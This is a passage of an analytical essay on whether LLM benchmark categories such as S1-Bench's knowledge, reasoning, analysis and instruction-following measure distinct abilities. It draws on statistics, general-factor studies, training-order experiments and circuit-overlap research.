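$$\lambda=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the model answers directly}\\ e^{-\alpha T/\tau} & \text{if it thinks first}\end{cases}$$

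where *α* is 0.9 times the reference model's success rate. Suppose the model thinks for exactly the average length. If the reference model always solves the problem, *λ* is 0.41, so thinking costs more than half the bonus. If it succeeds only a tenth of the time, *λ* is 0.91 and thinking costs little.

On easy problems, *When2Think* increased token use, the opposite of what the formula suggests. On GSM-Plus, a set of school-level word problems, the original 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 590 tokens and the *When2Think* version averaged 1,052. Three of the five competing methods that Shim and colleagues tested also used more tokens than the original. On the 2024 AIME, all six methods used fewer tokens than the original, and *When2Think* reduced the average from 14,195 to 10,236.

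Longer answers weren't necessarily worse on GSM-Plus. The original model got at least one of three tries right on 79.4% of the problems, and *When2Think* raised this to 85.7%. Thinkless wrote the most, at 1,799 tokens, and reached 85.8%. LC-R1 wrote the least, at 546 tokens, and was the only method that did slightly worse than the original model.

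## Whether the categories measure different abilities

Headings like "knowledge" and "reasoning" are a handy way to sort 422 questions, but they name separate abilities only if the models' results meet three conditions. Models that do well on some questions in a category should do well on the rest of it. Results within a category should agree more closely with each other than with results from other categories. Wrong answers within a category should also have a common cause, such as a missing fact.

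Psychologists call this requirement construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) defines it as whether measurements accurately reflect the phenomena they aim to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found frequent problems in how their makers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

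Zhang and colleagues tried to make the S1-Bench categories "orthogonal", meaning free of overlap, so that the questions would be diverse. Their reviewers checked that each question's meaning fitted its label, but models may still process two differently labelled questions in the same way.

### Questions on the border

"How many centimeters equal 1 meter?" counts as knowledge because the model has to recall a conversion, while "How many minutes equal 120 seconds?" counts as reasoning because it calls for arithmetic on times. But the second question also requires the model to recall that a minute has 60 seconds, so if it answers "3", either the recall or the division could have failed. An evaluator could find out which one by asking separately how many seconds a minute has and what 120 divided by 60 is.

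The question of whether an airplane or light is faster also counts as reasoning, but a model that knows roughly how fast each travels only has to compare the two speeds.

Telling English from Japanese requires knowledge of both languages, but it counts as analysis because the prompt supplies the text and the two options. Rephrased as "Which language does the word 'hello' come from?", the question would fit just as well under knowledge. Whether a question counts as analysis therefore depends partly on its form.

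Similarly, finding the length of "hello" in Python is classed as reasoning and counting the "y" in "yes" as instruction following, yet both depend on knowing which letters a token contains. A new "letters" category might not measure a single ability either. When Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 to count occurrences of a letter, it got worse at giving the length of a word.

Senthil Kumar found that thinking helped models with format constraints that require planning but hurt them on those that a single mistake can break. A category that contains both kinds could show no change on average even if thinking made half of its questions easier and the other half harder.

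### Fifteen questions per subcategory

Spread over 28 subcategories, 422 questions come to about 15 each. Suppose a model gets all 15 right. The lowest true accuracy *p* that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce a perfect score 2.5% of the time:

$$p^{15}=0.025\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=0.025^{1/15}\approx 0.78$$

A model with a perfect score on coreference might therefore fail more than one in five similar questions. For a perfect score on a whole category of about 105 questions, the same calculation gives a lower bound on accuracy of 96.5%, and for all 422 questions it gives 99.1%. To show that a model's accuracy on a subcategory is at least 95%, an evaluator would need 72 questions with no mistakes, or about 2,000 questions to cover all 28 subcategories.

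Comparing two models is even harder. If one model answers all 15 questions correctly, the other has to miss at least five for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. With 28 subcategories to compare, one or two differences could reach that level by chance. Sampling five answers to each question doesn't solve this, because the extra answers give no information about other questions of the same kind.

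Small samples also weaken correlations. If the true correlation between two abilities is *r*, and the reliabilities of the two tests (how consistently each one ranks the models) are *a* and *b*, the expected correlation between the scores is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r\sqrt{ab}$$

Two subcategories that measured exactly the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.4, would have an expected correlation of only 0.4. A reader could easily conclude from that figure that they measured different abilities.

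Near-perfect scores make reliability very low. Most of the large reasoning models scored above 99% on S1-Bench, so they hardly differ, and which of them misses a question is largely chance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that harder benchmarks have the same problem once the leading models approach the maximum score, because their scores no longer vary enough to show a correlation. S1-Bench scores are high by design, because the validator test removed the questions that small models got wrong.

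### What the S1-Bench results show

The three weakest reasoning models, whose scores leave more room for differences, ranked in the same order in all four categories: s1.1-7B first, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B second and Nemotron-8B last. If the four rankings were independent, they would all agree only once in 216 times. Malformed responses may partly explain this agreement, since they can lower a model's score in every category.

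Response lengths are more useful here because they vary widely and are available for all 28 models. The table shows rank correlations between the categories, calculated from each model's average response length on the English questions. A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order in both categories.

| | Knowledge | Instruction following | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
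| Knowledge | | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Instruction following | | | 0.63 |

By this measure, reasoning and knowledge are almost the same category, while instruction following is the most distinct.

The Chinese questions allow a further check. If a category is distinct, lengths on its English questions should correlate more strongly with lengths on its Chinese questions than with lengths in other Chinese categories. This is true of instruction following, where English lengths have a correlation of 0.65 with Chinese instruction following, compared with 0.43 for Chinese reasoning, 0.42 for Chinese knowledge and 0.27 for Chinese analysis. It is not true of knowledge, where English lengths correlate about as well with Chinese reasoning (0.82) as with Chinese knowledge (0.81).

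These figures are rough, because how long a model thinks reflects habit rather than ability, and many of the 28 models come from the same few families. But they suggest that whether an easy question tests knowledge or reasoning has little to do with how long a model thinks about it.

### One general factor

Harder benchmarks measure accuracy better because models' scores on them differ more. Researchers usually start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They calculate the correlation between every pair of columns, then look for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. This sum is the first principal component. Psychologists who find a large one in human test scores call it *g*, for general intelligence.

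If there are *K* benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variation is

$$\text{share}=\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With five benchmarks and an average correlation of 0.71, the first principal component explains 77% of the variance. It would explain 20% even if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, and for the same average correlation it explains a larger share when there are fewer benchmarks.

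Krakauer analysed 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, coding and science, and found a share of 90%, compared with typically 40 to 60% in human test batteries. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so Krakauer also removed the trend over time, which lowered the share to 77%.

Larger samples give similar results. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks, according to Krakauer. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, but up to three components were larger than random data of the same size would produce, so there is evidently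 some structure beyond the general factor.

Krakauer looked for that structure by subtracting the first component and correlating what remained. Competition maths and graduate-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were primary-school maths and coding (0.53), which suggests one group for hard reasoning and another for carrying out procedures. Most of the other correlations turned negative. Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialisation masked by the general factor, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, as these do, each model's remainders must add up to about zero, which forces their average correlation to around −0.25. The reported average is −0.24. The two positive pairs are well above this baseline, but the negative values overall are not evidence of a trade-off between skills.

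Krakauer also reports that the general factor weakened after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, with its share on four benchmarks falling from a peak of 92% to 64%. The 64% figure is based on only four models, so it could easily be due to chance.

Kearns used 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems. These smaller units are closer to the categories of a probe set. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It was as high as 0.93 between two tasks about looking up attributes in a list, and as low as 0.11 between judging sentences about sport and working out who is lying. After Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the average fell to 0.48, so model size explains only part of the agreement.

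The number of abilities identified in such data depends heavily on the statistical model. With a standard model, Kearns found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks share. Kearns then used a statistical model that lets a language model's size influence its abilities and links ability to score with an S-shaped curve, which flattens near chance level and near a perfect score. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

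Kearns argues that the dominant factor mostly reflected size. However, a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve must explain most of the change. The factors in these models can also correlate with each other, so a general ability could still underlie them.

Other studies also disagree about the number of abilities. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another of 60 models on 44 tasks that found eight skills. None of these analyses supports 28 separate abilities or the four in S1-Bench.

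A large general factor summarizes the scores and needn't correspond to a single mechanism inside the models. If developers make a model larger and train it on more text, its recall, arithmetic and grammar will probably all improve, even if each works differently.

### The order in which skills appear

Liu and colleagues followed models during training to see when each skill appeared. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, putting it in capitals, naming a country's capital and extracting a number from a sentence. Another 38 tasks combine simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. They tested about 20 saved versions of each model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training, and recorded when the model's accuracy on each task first passed 80%.

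The order was similar in all the models, which came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Copying and simple coreference came early, then changes of case, then changes of word form such as plurals, and then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

Part of this agreement may come from tasks that neither model in a pair learned, since Liu and colleagues put all of those together at the end of the order. The agreement also dropped substantially when they defined success relative to each model's own best score instead of using a fixed threshold. They argue that a relative threshold is misleading because a weak model can reach it while still doing the task badly.

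A stable order is consistent with either separate skills or a single ability. If copying takes little of that single ability and translating takes a lot, every model will learn to copy first. The order shows which tasks are harder for models, but tasks can differ in difficulty while drawing on the same ability.

The chained tasks test more directly whether the named skills are real components. If they are, a chained task should not appear before its parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the chained task appeared before one of its parts, and in three it appeared before both. All three involved giving a word's first letter. Noise could explain some of these reversals, but a model may also solve a chained task without going through the intended steps.

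For each task, Liu and colleagues also averaged a model's internal activity at the point where it begins to answer, using only prompts that it answered correctly. Chained tasks with similar averages had similar learning curves. The researchers used the curves of similar tasks to predict how accuracy on a task they had left out would develop, with an average *R*² of 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model (1 would be a perfect prediction). Groups based on this similarity would have some basis in how models work, unlike labels chosen by people.

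Changing a model's training shows whether skills can develop separately. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters on formal logic proofs, then on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. It compared this model with three other versions, one trained only on text, one that started on nested brackets, and one that started on procedures such as sorting. It tested all four on 17 of the tasks from Liu and colleagues.

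The model that started with logic finished at 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for text alone, 80.3% for brackets and 76.8% for procedures. Its lead was clearest on word forms, reading comprehension and chained tasks, where it beat the next best version by 5.5 to 6.7 points. On BLiMP, a grammar test, all four versions levelled off early at about the same score. Early training in logic therefore improved some skills but barely changed grammar, which would be surprising if all these tests measured one ability.

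The evidence for the finer categories is weaker. The seventeen tasks are split into four categories, so each has only a few, and Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of the versions with early training had learned. Models also learn simple string operations early in training, so a smaller gain on them may just mean there was less left to learn.

### Whether tasks use different parts of the network

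Tasks in two categories could also use different parts of the network. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks were about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject or choosing "she" for a heroine. The other five were about using language, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box.

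For each task they searched for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task nearly as well as the whole:

1. They gave the model pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as one about the capital of France and one about the capital of Italy.
2. They estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the right answer.
3. They kept the most important connections and replaced the activity on all the others with activity from the other prompt.
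4. They looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the performance.

The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in either one. The median overlap was 0.11, so two circuits of 100 connections each would typically share about 20. Naming a country's capital and naming the country of a capital had the highest overlap, at 0.43. The median was 0.15 between two tasks about form and 0.11 between a task about form and a task about use, so the overlaps do not clearly separate the two categories. An additional task, repeating the last of four random tokens, wasn't especially similar to any of the others.

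Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division when they tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. On a scale where 1 means performing as well as the full model, the median score was 0.11 when both tasks were about form and 0.14 when both were about use, but only 0.01 to 0.05 when the tasks came from different groups. Country and capital questions formed a small cluster of their own, which is some support for treating that kind of recall separately.

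Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found much sharper boundaries. They tested six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. The tasks covered four domains that neuroscientists associate with different human brain networks: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task, then compared these sets between tasks. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

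They then disrupted those neurons by replacing their activity with the activity from a prompt with a different answer. The table shows how much accuracy fell on other tasks.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Fall on tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
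| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Across all pairs of tasks, the average fall was 25.9% within domains and 2.5% between them. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks, so it accounts for about two thirds of the pairs within domains. Some of its tasks are very similar, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. If each domain counted equally, the average fall within domains would be about 19%, still far above the average between domains.

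Shared vocabulary could produce such groups without shared reasoning, since social questions mention people and physical ones mention objects. Han and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an old model that represents the meanings of these words but can't do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, only the language category was separate from the others.

It isn't clear why the two studies disagree about how sharp the boundaries are. They used different models and tasks, and whole circuits include less important parts that a search for the top 0.1% of neurons leaves out.

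The S1-Bench categories also mix these domains. The reasoning category includes questions about sums and code, which would count as formal reasoning, and questions about magnets and nails, which would count as physical reasoning. The analysis category includes questions about active and passive sentences, which test grammar, and questions about whether a speaker is apologising or blaming, which are closer to social reasoning. Han and colleagues did not test recall of facts, letter counting or format constraints, so their results don't show whether those deserve separate categories.

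Scores can show a large general factor even when skills use separate neurons. Two skills that use different parts of a network can still improve together whenever developers train a bigger or better model. Their scores would then correlate across models, which would hide a real difference in how the skills work.

### Hard for people, hard for models

Most categories are named after human skills, on the assumption that a question requires roughly the same skills from a model as from a person. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested a related assumption, that questions easy for people are also easy for models. They gave models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families questions of graded difficulty on addition, anagrams, geography, science and transforming information. The models did worse on questions that people find harder, but they made errors at every level of difficulty.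 Newer models had improved mostly on the hard questions, so they could solve some of those and still fail easy ones.

Those models are now old, and the best ones that Kelly and colleagues tested in 2026 make far fewer mistakes on easy text questions.

People and models find different parts of a task difficult. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a memory test in which a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 on the hard version with images, and about 0.98 across versions when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so remembering was their main problem. The models always had this record, but several still scored near zero on the hard version with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of what the image showed.

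The results also reversed on puzzles where the player has to complete a grid of patterns. People found the puzzles harder as text than as pictures, while models generally did better with text. "Working memory" is a reasonable name for what makes the box test hard for people, but for these models the difficulty would be better described as reading the image and using the information in it. Probe tasks call for the same caution, because a model counting letters may have trouble finding them, which people rarely do.

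### Categories as a checklist

Categories can be useful without matching separate abilities. For example, a quota for each category improves coverage by helping to prevent clusters of similar questions, such as SimpleQA's many questions about Colombian municipalities, even when the category boundaries are arbitrary.

Categories also help developers find faults. On the English S1-Bench questions, s1.1-14B averaged 960 tokens overall, with 2,233 on instructions and between 708 and 872 in the other categories. Qwen3-14B averaged 580 overall, with 286 on instructions and between 575 and 700 in the other categories. The overall averages show only that s1.1-14B uses more tokens. With the category averages, a developer would know to look at how it handles instructions, whether or not instruction following is a single ability. The CheckList user study supports this use, since a grid of capabilities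 helped practitioners find more bugs.

For these purposes, a category needs clear rules about what belongs in it and enough variety to catch different mistakes. Saying that a model is weak at temporal reasoning is a stronger claim and needs more evidence. An evaluator could write at least 70 new questions about time, then pair each with one question that tests only the fact and one that tests only the arithmetic. If the model gets both right but still fails the full question, it has trouble combining the two steps. Repeating the test with metres and centimetres would show whether the trouble is specific to time.
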